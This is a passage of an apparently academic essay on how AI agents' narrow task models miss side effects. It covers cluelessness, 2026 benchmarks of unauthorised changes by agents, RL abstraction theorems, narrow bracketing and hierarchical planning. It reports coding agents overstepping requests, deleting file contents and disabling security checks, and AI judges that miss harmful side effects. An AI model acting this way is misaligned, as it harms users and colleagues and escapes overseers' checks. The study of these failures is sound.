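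None of these replies excuses an agent that ignores the shared service. The story in which a breaks the service has a probability of 0.05, while the mirror-image story in which b breaks it has a probability of zero. Premise 3 is false for any side effect that one act makes systematically more likely than another. Greaves allows for this in a note, where she counts an effect as foreseeable for questions of expected value if we have clear overall reason to think it more likely after one act than after another, even if it is extremely unlikely either way. An agent whose task model leaves out the service hasn't compared the two stories, so it can't have judged them equally likely.

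We can also know that an act is risky without tracing all its effects. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that we have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. Checking who is using a machine before restarting it is plausibly one such pattern, even though nobody can predict what a particular check will lead to in fifty years.

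### Consequences that point both ways

Other effects are neither symmetrical nor clearly worse on one side. Greaves calls this situation complex cluelessness. We have some reason to think that the unforeseen effects of one act will be systematically better, some reason to think the same of the other act, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. The standard estimate of its effectiveness counts only the deaths it prevents among children under five. Preventing those deaths also affects the size of the population for generations, which may matter more than the direct benefit, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population is good or bad. These arguments are not mirror images of each other, so indifference does not apply. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between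 simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.)

A coding agent could face a case like this when it decides whether to publish the details of a security flaw it has fixed. Publishing them helps others repair their systems, but it also helps attackers find unrepaired ones.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose in such cases. It represents a person's uncertainty with a set of probability functions instead of one. One act is better than another if its expected value is at least as high on every function in the set and higher on at least one. When an act is better for some group of people on some functions and worse on others, the person may set that group aside and decide by the effects on everyone else.

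In their example, a donor can pay for bednets that save a child, worth 10, or grant a wish to a sick child, worth 1. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 0.3 if she grants the wish. If she pays for bednets, suppose it lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Granting the wish is then worth 1 + 5 = 6 overall, and the bednets are worth anything from 30 down to −60, so neither is better. With future generations set aside, the bednets win by 10 to 1. (Kollin and colleagues use 0.3 as the lower limit, but then the bednets could never be better for future generations than the wish, so the example needs a slightly lower figure.)

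Kollin and colleagues develop two versions of the idea. The first drops every beneficiary for whom it is unclear which act is better. The second, which they prefer, uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom it is clear. The first can violate the principle that an act which is better in every possible state is better overall. Both can rank options in a circle, which might let someone lead a person who follows them through a series of choices that gives up value for nothing. Kollin and colleagues answer this objection by extending the idea to sequences of choices.

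Setting consequences aside in this way would not let an agent ignore the shared service, even if it had only a vague idea of the danger. Suppose it knows only that act a has between a 0.01 and a 0.2 chance of breaking the service. The expected loss then lies between 0.4 and 8, and a is worse for the people who use the service throughout that range. The agent knows that a is bad for them, though not how bad, so it has no reason to set the effects on them aside. It may still be unable to rank the two acts overall, because a is now worth anything from 1 to 8.6 and b is worth 8. In that case it can try to find out more about the service or ask someone.

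### Measuring side effects

An ordinary benchmark records whether an agent finished its task, so it measures U but not L. Several groups tried to measure both in 2026. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised. After a run, a program replays the agent's changes, checks whether they achieved the goal and flags any that are not on the list. For example, one request is to move a review meeting to 11 o'clock. The meeting includes people from outside the organisation, and an agent that sends them invitations has gone beyond the request.

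Eleven language models each attempted every task once. They achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. Of the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. That figure includes runs on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the right response was to ask a question and any change counted as a violation. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

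The comparison between models is most relevant to the difference between task value and true value. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the goal almost equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Someone choosing between them by task success would have had almost no basis for preferring either. Violations were also about twice as common when the target was part of a series or had related records in another program as when it was more or less isolated.

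The benchmark counts every unauthorised change as a violation, even if it is harmless, so a superfluous comment on an internal ticket counts as much as a message to the wrong customer. Human reviewers could not reach a majority on some of the changes. About half of the runs with a violation had an effect that people outside the organisation could see. In a smaller trial, requiring the agent to ask for confirmation cut violations by 52 to 71% for three models, but lowered their success rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. The benchmark doesn't measure how much harm each violation does, so these results don't settle whether the reduction is worth the lower success rate.

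Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) use *VeriHarm-Bench* to test whether agents cause actual damage. They start from coding tasks that already have a test of correctness. A language model makes a small change to the wording of a task, either leaving something unspecified or giving the agent more discretion, and writes a second test that detects one kind of harm. An agent then attempts the new version. Unless the agent both completes the task and causes the harm, the language model revises the wording and tries again, up to five times in all. This produced 1,046 candidates, and they kept the 150 that other models rated highest for quality.

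In one example, the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, without appending the same material again if it is rerun. The agent's script empties the source file after copying it. This meets the requirement and passes the original test, but it erases the contents of a file the user never asked it to change. A script that prevented duplicates another way and left the source file alone would have had the same task value.

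Chen and colleagues then tested frontier agents that had not been used to build the benchmark, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On average, they completed 95.1% of the tasks. They completed the task and caused the harm in 58.2% of all cases, and completed it without the harm in only 37.0%. Every task was included because it had already led some agent into harm, so these figures don't estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary work. But those earlier agents were weaker than the ones tested, so greater capability had not removed the problem.

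How often a coding agent goes beyond its request depends heavily on the prompt and on the product running the model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding products on 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that happens to contain the only copy of some production passwords. One comparison used pairs of prompts identical except for a passage stating what the user had authorised. Claude Code never went beyond the request when the passage was included, but did so in 17.1% of cases when it was removed. Users rarely list everything that is off limits, so the 17.1% rate is probably closer to normal use. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs depending on the product, and the lowest rates came from a product that stops to ask before continuing.

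Not all of an agent's extra changes are damage. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that on a standard set of programming tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. Most of the extra edits were to tests. Outside the test files the ratio was only 1.09, and by the study's measure 88.7% of the agents' code changes were necessary, compared with 86.4% of the developers'. Evidence from real use is also hard to turn into a rate of harm. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and classed 10.2% of the episodes of misalignment between developer and agent as overreach, but that is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions.

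Developers increasingly use other AI models to judge long agent runs, and these judges seem to be weakest on side effects. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), the best judge, GPT-5.5, correctly labelled 77.7% of critical mistakes but only 24.1% of harmful side effects. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly labelled 75.8% and 12.1%. Some of the gap may come from judges detecting a problem but putting it in the wrong category. Where they missed the problem altogether, an agent trained on their verdicts would receive full reward for act c.

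## When a local model is enough for planning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have proved several theorems about when an agent can leave most of its surroundings out of its task model and still plan as well as if it had modelled all of them. The theorems all measure the quality of a plan by the agent's own reward, which limits what they imply about side effects.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action a in a state s, the environment moves to a state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward that depends on s and a (and sometimes on s′). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, and an optimal policy has the highest value.

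### A rover and its satellite

Suppose a rover is crossing a planet to reach a target site and loses reward whenever it fails to move forward. A satellite can send it a route plan, which makes its later steps more likely to succeed. Whether the satellite sends one depends on its battery and perhaps on what other rovers need. The rover can ignore the satellite's battery and the other rovers if it can predict how likely it is to receive a plan at the next step.

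*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) turns this idea into a theorem. It describes the state as a list of variables, with a diagram of which variables and actions directly affect which others. The agent's model contains only some of the variables, called local, which must include every variable that directly affects the agent's observations or reward. For the rover, the local variables are its position and whether it has a plan, and the satellite's battery is outside the model.

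At each step, the local model also needs the probability of the outside events that directly affect the local variables, given the part of the local history that helps to predict them. For the rover, this is the probability that the satellite will send a plan, given that it has not sent one so far. Oliehoek and colleagues call the full set of these predictions the influence on the agent. They prove that if the influence is exact, the best policy in the local model has the same expected reward as the best policy in the full model. The theorem covers a finite number of steps and assumes a known model of the whole environment and fixed policies for any other agents.

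Another agent's policy can be fixed and still respond to what the planning agent does, because it can depend on everything that other agent has seen. Even a learning algorithm counts as a fixed policy. The theorem therefore covers a colleague who locks his files after the coding agent's second restart, provided that the predictions take the earlier restarts into account.

The local model can be much smaller than the full model. Suppose the rover has 10 possible locations, and the satellite has 5 possible battery levels and always observes its current level exactly. By the fourth step, the full model of the rover's problem has 100,000 states, because it has to track everything the satellite may have seen and done. The local model has 50, one for each combination of a location and one of five possibilities for when, if ever, a plan arrived. Someone still has to calculate the influence, which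 here means tracking about 5,000 combinations of the satellite's battery level and history.

A local model can also be larger than the full one. In another example from Oliehoek and colleagues, two robots search a house for a lost object, and each has to remember a lot of history to predict where the other is. With ten rooms, the straightforward local model has 1.6 billion states by the fourth step, while the full model has about 1 billion. If the object stays where it is and the robots move predictably, the local model has only 3,200 states and the full model has 640,000.

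### When the prediction is only approximate

An agent will usually have to learn the influence from data. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, work out how much reward it can lose by planning with an estimate Î instead of the exact influence I. Their result covers agents that can observe all of their local variables. If the agent acts for h steps and no single reward is larger than R in size, the loss is at most

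2h²R · max ‖I − Î‖₁.

Here ‖I − Î‖₁ adds up the errors in the predicted probabilities, and the maximum runs over every step and every relevant local history.

Suppose a car will arrive at a crossing with probability 0.30 and the agent predicts 0.35. The errors for "car" and "no car" add up to 0.1. If this is the largest error, then over h = 10 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 2 × 100 × 0.1 = 20. This bound is no help, because two policies' total rewards can't differ by more than 20 anyway. The bound is informative only when the largest error is below 1/h.

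Congeduti and colleagues accept that the bound may be too conservative because it assumes the worst error at every step. They tested the method in simulations of the rover, a traffic network and a team of firefighters. In each, they trained a neural network to predict the influence and solved the local model exactly. The agent's policy improved as the neural network's average error fell, and the rover's policy was close to optimal after six passes through the training data.

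The theorem requires more than a low average error, since the network can have one and still be badly wrong about a history that is rare in its training data. Congeduti and colleagues collected those data with an agent that acted at random, and a more capable policy may lead to situations that random actions hardly ever produce.

### Parts of the world the agent cannot change

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the parts of the world that an agent's actions don't affect. They call these parts exogenous and write x for them and e for the rest of the state. The transition probabilities then split into

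P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a).

They also assume that the reward is a sum of two terms, one that depends only on x and one that may depend on e, x and a. The agent can't influence the total it receives from the first term, so any policy that is optimal for the second term is optimal for the whole problem.

Their example is a mobile phone network whose operator wants as few customers as possible to have slow connections. The number of slow connections depends heavily on news, traffic accidents and the weather, which makes it hard to tell whether a new setting has helped. By their estimate, the number of trial runs needed to measure a policy's value is proportional to the variance of the total reward. If outside events contribute a variance of 9 and the rest of the reward independently contributes 1, removing the outside part cuts the number of trial runs by a factor of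 ten. If the two parts tend to offset each other, removing the outside part can increase the number of trial runs needed.

A loss that is the same for every act does not change which act is best, and the theorem extends this point from single choices to sequences of actions. It removes only the exogenous reward, so exogenous variables stay in the model wherever they affect e or the remaining reward. In the shop example, the number of customers tomorrow is exogenous if the repair doesn't change how many people visit. The agent still needs to model that number, because a repair is worth more on a busy day. Any reward satisfies the assumption about sums if we put all of it in the second term, but then there is nothing to remove.

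Dietterich and colleagues also provide algorithms that look for exogenous variables in records of past actions. The algorithms search for the largest part of the state they can find whose next value the agent's actions don't help predict, within a small tolerance. A variable that the agent rarely affects might pass this test. If past restarts of the database almost never coincided with a running job, the job's survival could look exogenous. The method might then remove the penalty for losing the job from the reward, even though the designer put it there.

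### Models that agree only about values

A model can also be wrong about what will happen and still be good enough for planning. Many planning methods start from a function v that gives every state a provisional value, and improve it step by step. For a policy π, each step calculates the expected value of

r + γ · v(s′),

where r is the reward and γ is a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent to the environment if this calculation gives the same result with either of them in every state. The definition applies to a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions. A planner that uses only those policies and functions loses nothing by using the model.

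Restarting the shared database makes the tests pass with probability 0.95 and destroys a colleague's job with probability 0.4. Suppose v is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. A model in which a restart makes the tests pass just as often but never destroys a job gives the correct expected value of v, so it is equivalent to the real environment for this action and this function. It is no longer equivalent if we add a second function, w, which is 1 if the job is destroyed and 0 otherwise, because the expected value of w is 0.4 in the real environment and 0 in the model.

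Grimm and colleagues prove that requiring a model to agree with the environment for more policies or functions can rule out models but never add any. Requiring agreement for all policies and all functions leaves only a perfect model. They also show that a model that agrees with the environment on several functions agrees on every weighted sum of them. A model that is right about v and w is therefore also right about v − 0.5w and v − 0.1w, so two people who disagree about how much a lost job matters can use the same model. That model may still be wrong about how often the tests pass when the job is lost, but this matters only if the loss is worse in some of those cases than in others.

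Value equivalence is attractive because agents have limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model trained to predict transitions as accurately as possible may not be value equivalent, even if the agent could have represented a model that was. They argue that the principle underlies the success of several systems, including MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), credits the principle with producing models that ignore whatever is unrelated to the task. If the task is to pass the tests, such a model would ignore the colleague's job.

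### Effects that leave the task

These theorems cover influence that flows into the task. An agent that predicts this influence correctly can plan perfectly. The agent's influence on the world outside the task matters only if it later affects the agent's own part of the world or changes its reward. Oliehoek and colleagues say in a footnote that an agent's outgoing influence on others is "irrelevant for best response computation", where a best response is the policy that earns the agent the most reward.

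In the traffic simulation by Congeduti and colleagues, for example, the agent controls the lights at one of four crossings and tries to keep as few vehicles as possible waiting there. Cars it sends away can re-enter the network and come back, so the agent has reason to predict how its outflow will affect later arrivals. It can ignore cars that get stuck elsewhere and never return.

Suppose one timing of the lights leaves 4 cars waiting at the agent's crossing and 20 at the other three, and another leaves 5 and 8. An agent with an exact local model chooses the first timing, so 24 cars are waiting instead of 13. The agent has chosen the best timing for the one crossing that its reward covers, so the local model isn't at fault.

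The designer can correct this by changing the reward. If losing a colleague's job carries a penalty, the loss affects the reward, so the theorem requires a local variable for it. The model need not grow much, because Oliehoek and colleagues allow a single local variable, such as a count of how many other agents have taken a certain action, to stand in for many outside ones. For the database, one variable could record whether anyone's job is running. The influence supplies its probability, 0.4, and the agent needs no model of who the users are or what they are doing. With a penalty of 0.5, the local model gives 0.75 for the restart and 0.90 for the private copy, the same values that a model of everyone on the machine gives.

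An agent can therefore take other people into account even if we assume that its reward depends only on local variables. But someone has to decide which effects on those people belong in the reward before anyone can work out which variables the model needs.

Some methods for planning for a whole team specify each agent's outgoing influence, meaning its effect on the other agents. Each agent then looks for its best local policy with that influence. A designer could borrow this idea by requiring, for example, that the coding agent's plan leave other users' jobs running. The agent would then need a model good enough to tell which plans do so.

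### A bin that may be hazardous

Whether a local model is good enough also depends on which plans the agent might use. Suppose a robot empties bins, and each bin has a 0.2 chance of containing hazardous waste. Tipping a safe bin is worth 1, tipping a hazardous one is worth −9, and leaving a bin alone is worth 0. The robot can also inspect a bin first, which reveals whether it is hazardous but subtracts 0.1 from the payoff.

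| Plan | Safe bin (0.8) | Hazardous bin (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tip it | 1 | −9 | −1 |
| Inspect it, then tip it if safe | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

If the reward were 1 for every emptied bin, a model that treated all bins alike would be enough, and the robot would tip every one. With the −9 included, a model that merges the two kinds of bin can still have the correct average value for tipping, −1, and so correctly rank leaving a bin above tipping it. But it can't represent the third plan, because it contains no difference between bins for an inspection to reveal. In the model, tipping is still worth −1 after an inspection, so inspecting only loses 0.1. The robot therefore leaves every bin alone and gives up 0.7 each time.

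The loss doesn't depend on the chance of hazardous waste being exactly 0.2. If that chance is p, tipping is worth 1 − 10p and inspecting first is worth 0.9 − p. Inspecting first is the best plan whenever p is between about 0.011 and 0.9, so the merged model is adequate only if almost all bins are safe or almost all are hazardous.

Correct averages are thus enough to compare acts that treat all bins alike, but not to evaluate a policy that depends on which kind a bin is. If the states describe what the robot knows about a bin, the merged model is value-equivalent for policies that tip or leave a bin immediately, but not for one that tips a bin after finding it safe. An engineer who tested the model only on immediate tipping and leaving would miss this error.

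The other two theorems do not permit the merger. Influence-based abstraction requires the kind of bin as a local variable because it affects the reward, even though the robot can't see it without inspecting the bin. The kind of bin is also exogenous, since the robot can't change it, but it stays in the model because the reward for tipping depends on it.

The coding agent's task model can fail in the same way. A model that merges "job running" with "no job running" can still have the correct average of 0.75 for the restart, so the agent will correctly avoid it. But the model will show no benefit from checking for a job first, which is the best plan at 0.93, or from asking a colleague.

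### The smallest world an agent cannot tell from the real one

Value equivalence depends on which policies and functions someone chooses. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri avoid that choice in *AI in a vat* (2025). They want to build simplified virtual environments in which developers can test AI agents before releasing them. They start from the thought experiment of a brain in a vat, which might be unable to tell that it had no body if a computer fed it the right signals. Likewise, a virtual environment only has to reproduce how an agent's actions lead to the observations and reward it receives.

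No agent, however capable, can distinguish between virtual environments that give the same probabilities of outcomes for every sequence of actions. Developers can therefore choose among them based on other properties, such as how little memory they need or how easy they are to interpret. Some may also run backwards in time, which lets developers trace what led to a bad outcome. Rosas and colleagues show that there is a trade-off between efficiency and ease of interpretation, and that no single model is best in every respect.

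This reduces the dependence on particular policies. Two kinds of bin that look different when inspected must stay separate in the virtual environment, even if the agent under test would never inspect a bin. The environment also preserves observations irrelevant to the agent's task.

But the environment still depends on what comes back to the agent. Suppose the restart destroys the colleague's job and the agent never receives any sign of it. A virtual machine with a job that dies would then produce the same outcomes for the agent as one with no job, so the smallest adequate environment doesn't need to distinguish them. The agent would behave in it as it would on the real machine, which is what the developers want, but the test wouldn't record the harm. To detect the harm, the developers would have to add an output, visible to them but not to the agent, that shows whether the job survives.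 They would still need this output if they ran the environment backwards, since they can trace the causes only of outcomes that the environment represents.

The choice of test tasks also affects what different agents leave out. Nayebi proves that, under certain minimality assumptions, any two agents whose shortfall on the same tasks approaches zero must make the same decision-relevant distinctions, though they may encode them differently. If success on those tasks never depends on whether other people's jobs survive, switching between such agents will not add those jobs to the task model.

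## Many local decisions, one wider result

An agent with a good model for each of its tasks can still do badly overall, because each choice it makes can change the value of the others. An early choice may determine which later ones are available. Separate choices, even simultaneous ones, may also have results that combine badly.

### What an outcome leaves open

Savage treats a cash prize as a single act by letting the best purchase it allows stand for all the others. The rule behind this comes a few pages earlier in his book. If a person is free to choose any act f from a set F, the value of having that choice is

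v(F) = max E(f),

the expected value of the best act in the set. This is a continuation value, meaning the value of the later choices that an outcome leaves open.

The rule assumes that whoever chooses later will find the best act and will want the same things as the person deciding now. The set must also include acts that depend on what she learns in between, such as the robot's plan to tip a bin only if an inspection shows it is safe. If such acts are missing, v(F) will be too low.

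A coding agent is more likely than a person planning her own week to overestimate the value of the choices an outcome leaves open. Suppose the agent can get a login page to pass its tests in two ways. A proper fix leaves the program worth 9. A quicker fix switches off a security check, which leaves the program worth 10 if someone restores the check next week and 2 if nobody does. By Savage's rule the quick fix is worth 10, because the best later choice is to restore the check. But if the chance that someone restores it is p, the quick fix has an expected value of 2 + 8p, which exceeds 9 only if p is above 0.875. A person planning her own week might be that reliable about following through. The agent's session usually ends with the task, and the next person to work on the program may never learn that the check is off.

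If passing the tests gives a task utility of 1, both fixes score 1, and the agent has no reason to consider what happens next week.

### Two doors out of a room

Researchers in reinforcement learning meet this problem when they divide a long task into subtasks. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich describes a method in which a programmer arranges the subtasks in a hierarchy and the agent learns a policy for each. In one example, a taxi loses 1 point for every action and gains 20 for delivering its passenger. From one starting state, the taxi loses 2 points fetching the passenger and then gains a net 12 delivering him, for a total of 10. The 12 is the continuation value of having fetched the passenger, which the main task takes into account but the policy for fetching does not.

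Dietterich distinguishes two standards for the result. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Neither standard guarantees the best possible policy, because the hierarchy may rule that policy out. The taxi, for instance, cannot pick anyone up during the subtask of driving to a location.

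Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal in the next one in as few steps as possible. The near door is 3 steps away and 10 steps from the goal, while the far door is 5 steps away and 4 steps from the goal. If the subtask is "leave the room", its best policy is to take the near door, and the robot needs a total of 13 steps. It would have needed only 9 through the far door. The 13-step route is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. Dietterich illustrates the same problem with a maze.

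The programmer can correct this by giving each exit its continuation value, −10 for the near door and −4 for the far one. The robot then compares −13 with −9 and takes the far door. The values don't have to be exact. The far door takes 2 extra steps, so the robot chooses correctly whenever the far door's value is more than 2 higher than the near door's. Dean and Lin, whom Dietterich credits with the idea, proposed an algorithm that starts with guessed values and corrects them using the resulting policies. They proved that it converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the whole problem repeatedly, which may take as long as solving it without dividing it up.

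Recursive optimality lets the agent learn a subtask once, without reference to what comes after, and reuse it wherever it is needed. The drawback appears when the later tasks differ. Suppose that half the time the goal is elsewhere, 2 steps from the near door and 8 from the far one. On average both doors now leave 6 steps to go, so a robot using correct average values takes the near door every time and averages (13 + 5) / 2 = 9 steps. A robot that knew the destination would need 9 steps for one goal and 5 for the other, an average of 7. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that a designer using MAXQ can add such information to selected subtasks, which gives hierarchical optimality where it matters and keeps the other subtasks simple.

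A subtask can also have several policies that are equally good locally but lead to different situations afterwards. If both doors were 3 steps away, using either would complete "leave the room" equally well. MAXQ breaks such ties with a fixed ordering of the actions so that learning settles on one policy, but the ordering doesn't depend on which door helps later.

A badly chosen end condition can trap the robot in an endless loop, which is worse than a detour. Dietterich considers a case where the robot can also move back towards the first room, and its subtask in the second room ends when it either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most places in the second room, the shortest way to end the subtask is to leave through a door. The robot then returns to the first room, where its subtask is again to leave, so it goes back and forth forever, completing a subtask each time.

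### Choosing gambles one at a time

Choices can also combine badly when neither comes first. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave people two decisions to make together:

- Choose between A, a sure gain of $240, and B, a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and a 75% chance to gain nothing.
- Choose between C, a sure loss of $750, and D, a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and a 25% chance to lose nothing.

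With large hypothetical amounts like these, 73% chose A and D, compared with 60% when the stakes were small and real. The table shows the combined outcomes of each pair of choices when the gambles are independent.

| Choices | Combined result | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | lose $510 for certain | −$510 |
| A and D | 25% gain $240, 75% lose $760 | −$510 |
| B and C | 25% gain $250, 75% lose $750 | −$500 |
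| B and D | 6.25% gain $1,000, 37.5% nothing, 56.25% lose $1,000 | −$500 |

B and C together have the same chances as A and D, with $10 more in each case. The popular pair, A and D, is therefore dominated, meaning that anyone who prefers more money to less would do better with B and C. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. Someone who chooses A gives up $10 of expected value to avoid a risk, then takes on a risk of the same size by choosing D, with no increase in expected value.

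Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, prove that this can happen to almost anyone who makes such choices separately. Their theorem uses the risk premium, which is a gamble's expected value minus the sure amount that a person finds equally good. If adding a fixed sum to every outcome of some gamble changes the risk premium of someone who chooses separately, there is a pair of independent decisions in which she will choose a dominated combination.

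Someone who always dislikes risk can still end up worse off by judging each choice separately. Suppose her utility for a gain of x dollars is √x. An even chance of $0 or $100 is worth (½ × 10)² = $25 to her, which is $25 below its expected value. If both outcomes are $576 higher, the gamble is worth (½ × 24 + ½ × 26)² = $625, only $1 below its expected value. She would therefore take $26 over the first gamble, but take the second gamble over $624. Together, these choices give her an even chance of $602 or $702. The opposite choices would have given her an even chance of $624 or $724.

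The people who escape are those with constant absolute risk aversion, whose risk premium for a gamble stays the same whatever fixed sum is added to it. If such a person dislikes risk, we can write her utility for x dollars as −e^(−rx), where r is a positive number. For independent gambles x and y, the expected utility of the total is

−E(e^(−rx)) · E(e^(−ry)).

Each decision affects only one of the two factors, and the gamble that is best on its own makes that factor as small as possible, so her separate choices are also the best combination. If the gambles are correlated, the formula no longer splits into separate factors. Then only people who are indifferent to risk can be sure that their separate choices form the best combination, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that economists widely agree that constant absolute risk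 aversion is not the best description of how people behave.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also repeated the experiment at University College London with 190 participants, most of them students. The dominated combination, A and D, was chosen by 28% of participants when the payments were real, up to £10, and by 54% when the amounts were hypothetical and a hundred times larger. Another group chose from the four combinations with the gambles already added up, and nobody chose the dominated one. In a survey of the US public, adding up the gambles reduced the share choosing the dominated combination from 66% to 6%. For another pair of gambles in the survey, the share fell only from about 50% to 29%, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for the smaller drop.

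The 28% does not measure how many people choose separately. According to *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), the design can rule out that someone considers her choices together, but not that she considers them separately, and it provides no evidence about people who avoid A and D. Rabin and Weizsäcker's statistical model estimates that people make about 89% of decisions separately, but it relies on the strong assumption that everyone has the same preferences. A dislike of complicated gambles is unlikely to explain the result instead, because the two pairs are about equally complicated, as *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) points out.

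Considering some choices together can help even when it is impractical to consider them all together. In *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, Ke and Zhang (2026) study a person who sorts her sources of income into groups, evaluates the risk within each group jointly, and then combines the results. They find that dominated choices are easier to avoid when the groups are fewer and larger.

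Language models may share the preferences that make it costly for people to make choices separately. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2023 and 2024 questions from psychology experiments. Claude 3 Opus answered four of six questions about preferences as most people do, while the older Claude 2 did so on only one. Telling the models to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility brought their answers closer to the theory. That instruction would not be enough to prevent dominated combinations, because the person with utility √x maximises expected utility in each decision and still ends up $22 short.

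### Copies that share a budget or a codebase

Optimising each decision separately is safe if the total value is the sum of the separate values, no choice uses up anything another choice needs, and the people who bear the results are indifferent to risk. If they are risk-averse, they must have constant absolute risk aversion, and the risks must be independent. Independence alone is not enough, as the example of the person with utility √x shows.

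A shared budget violates the condition about resources. Suppose five copies of a coding agent work on separate tasks and share $100 for computing. Each copy can follow a $50 plan worth 10 or a $20 plan worth 8. The $50 plan is better for any single task, but if every copy chooses it, the first two spend the whole budget and the other three achieve nothing, for a total of 20. If all five had used the $20 plan, the total would have been 40.

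Putting a price on spending can correct this without giving any copy information about the others. If each dollar spent reduces a plan's value by 0.1, the $50 plan is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the $20 plan is worth 8 − 2 = 6, so every copy chooses the $20 plan. Any price between about 0.07 and 0.40 would work. The price is an estimate of what a dollar is worth to the other copies, just as the value of an exit is an estimate of how useful a door is for the rest of the journey. Somebody has to set the price, and one that works for five copies may be wrong for two.

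In a shared codebase, the combined value of several changes often isn't the sum of their separate values. Suppose one copy of an agent renames a function and updates every place that uses it, while another copy adds a feature that calls the function by its old name. Each change passes the tests on its own, but the merged program doesn't run. Testing the merged program would catch this, but it might not catch wasted effort, such as two copies fixing the same fault in different ways that both work.

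Risks are harder to keep separate, because the copies are so similar. Suppose 20 copies each use a shortcut with a 1% chance of breaking that copy's part of the program, and the programmers can repair three broken parts in a day. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than three parts break is about one in 23,000. If all the failures have the same cause, such as a misleading sentence in a prompt that every copy received, all 20 parts break together, and the chance of that is one in 100. The expected number of broken parts is 0.2 in both cases, so analyzing one copy at a time cannot distinguish them.

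The copies' mistakes can be correlated even if the copies cannot communicate. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) examines model instances that run without shared memory or knowledge of one another, as in customer service systems that handle requests in parallel. Across 82 models from 11 families, how a prompt framed a choice broadly affected the answers, although some families were much more susceptible than others. Copies of a susceptible model that receive the same prompt are likely to favor the same option.

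### Acts as parts of plans

If acts that are good individually can be bad together, perhaps an agent should never evaluate them individually. The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that rational choice properly applies to plans, and that an act is rational only because it is part of a rationally chosen plan.

One of his examples is an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a truck built for one ton. It could carry both at once, at the risk of damaging the springs. Suppose each delivery is worth 10, a trip costs 1, and the expected damage from overloading is 4. Taking only the gold or only the silver is worth 9, and taking both in one trip is worth 20 − 1 − 4 = 15, so the overloaded trip is the best single act. But making two trips is worth 18. An agent that compares single acts will never choose to carry the gold alone, because that is a good choice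 only as part of a plan that includes a second trip.

It doesn't follow that the agent should look for the plan with the highest expected value, because there is usually no such plan. One can nearly always extend a plan by adding another worthwhile goal. Pollock describes an office robot that can deliver a document to either of two offices, where delivering it to the first is slightly better. Adding "and then recharge the battery" to the plan for the second office makes that plan the more valuable one. Adding the same step to the plan for the first office reverses the order again.

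Only a plan for the rest of the agent's existence leaves nothing to add, and such a plan is the lifelong decision Savage described. Pollock replies that no real agent could construct it. An agent that distinguished just 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10⁹⁰. He cites an estimate that the universe contains only 10⁷⁸ elementary particles.

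People nevertheless solve some enormous problems easily. In another of Pollock's examples, there are 300 blocks on a table, each with a button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and each block removed earns $100. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm succeeds with those only one time in ten. It always succeeds with the others. The agent gets 300 presses and can pay $1 to look at the table between presses. A first press on any block is worth 0.55 × 100 − 2 = $53. A second press on a block that is still there is worth only 0.1 × 100 − 2 = $8, because the block must be greasy. So the best plan is to press every button once and never look. People can find this plan without working out what to do in the vast number of situations it avoids.

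Pollock's alternative is for an agent to keep a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out, and to improve it piece by piece. It judges a new plan P by how much P would add to the master plan M:

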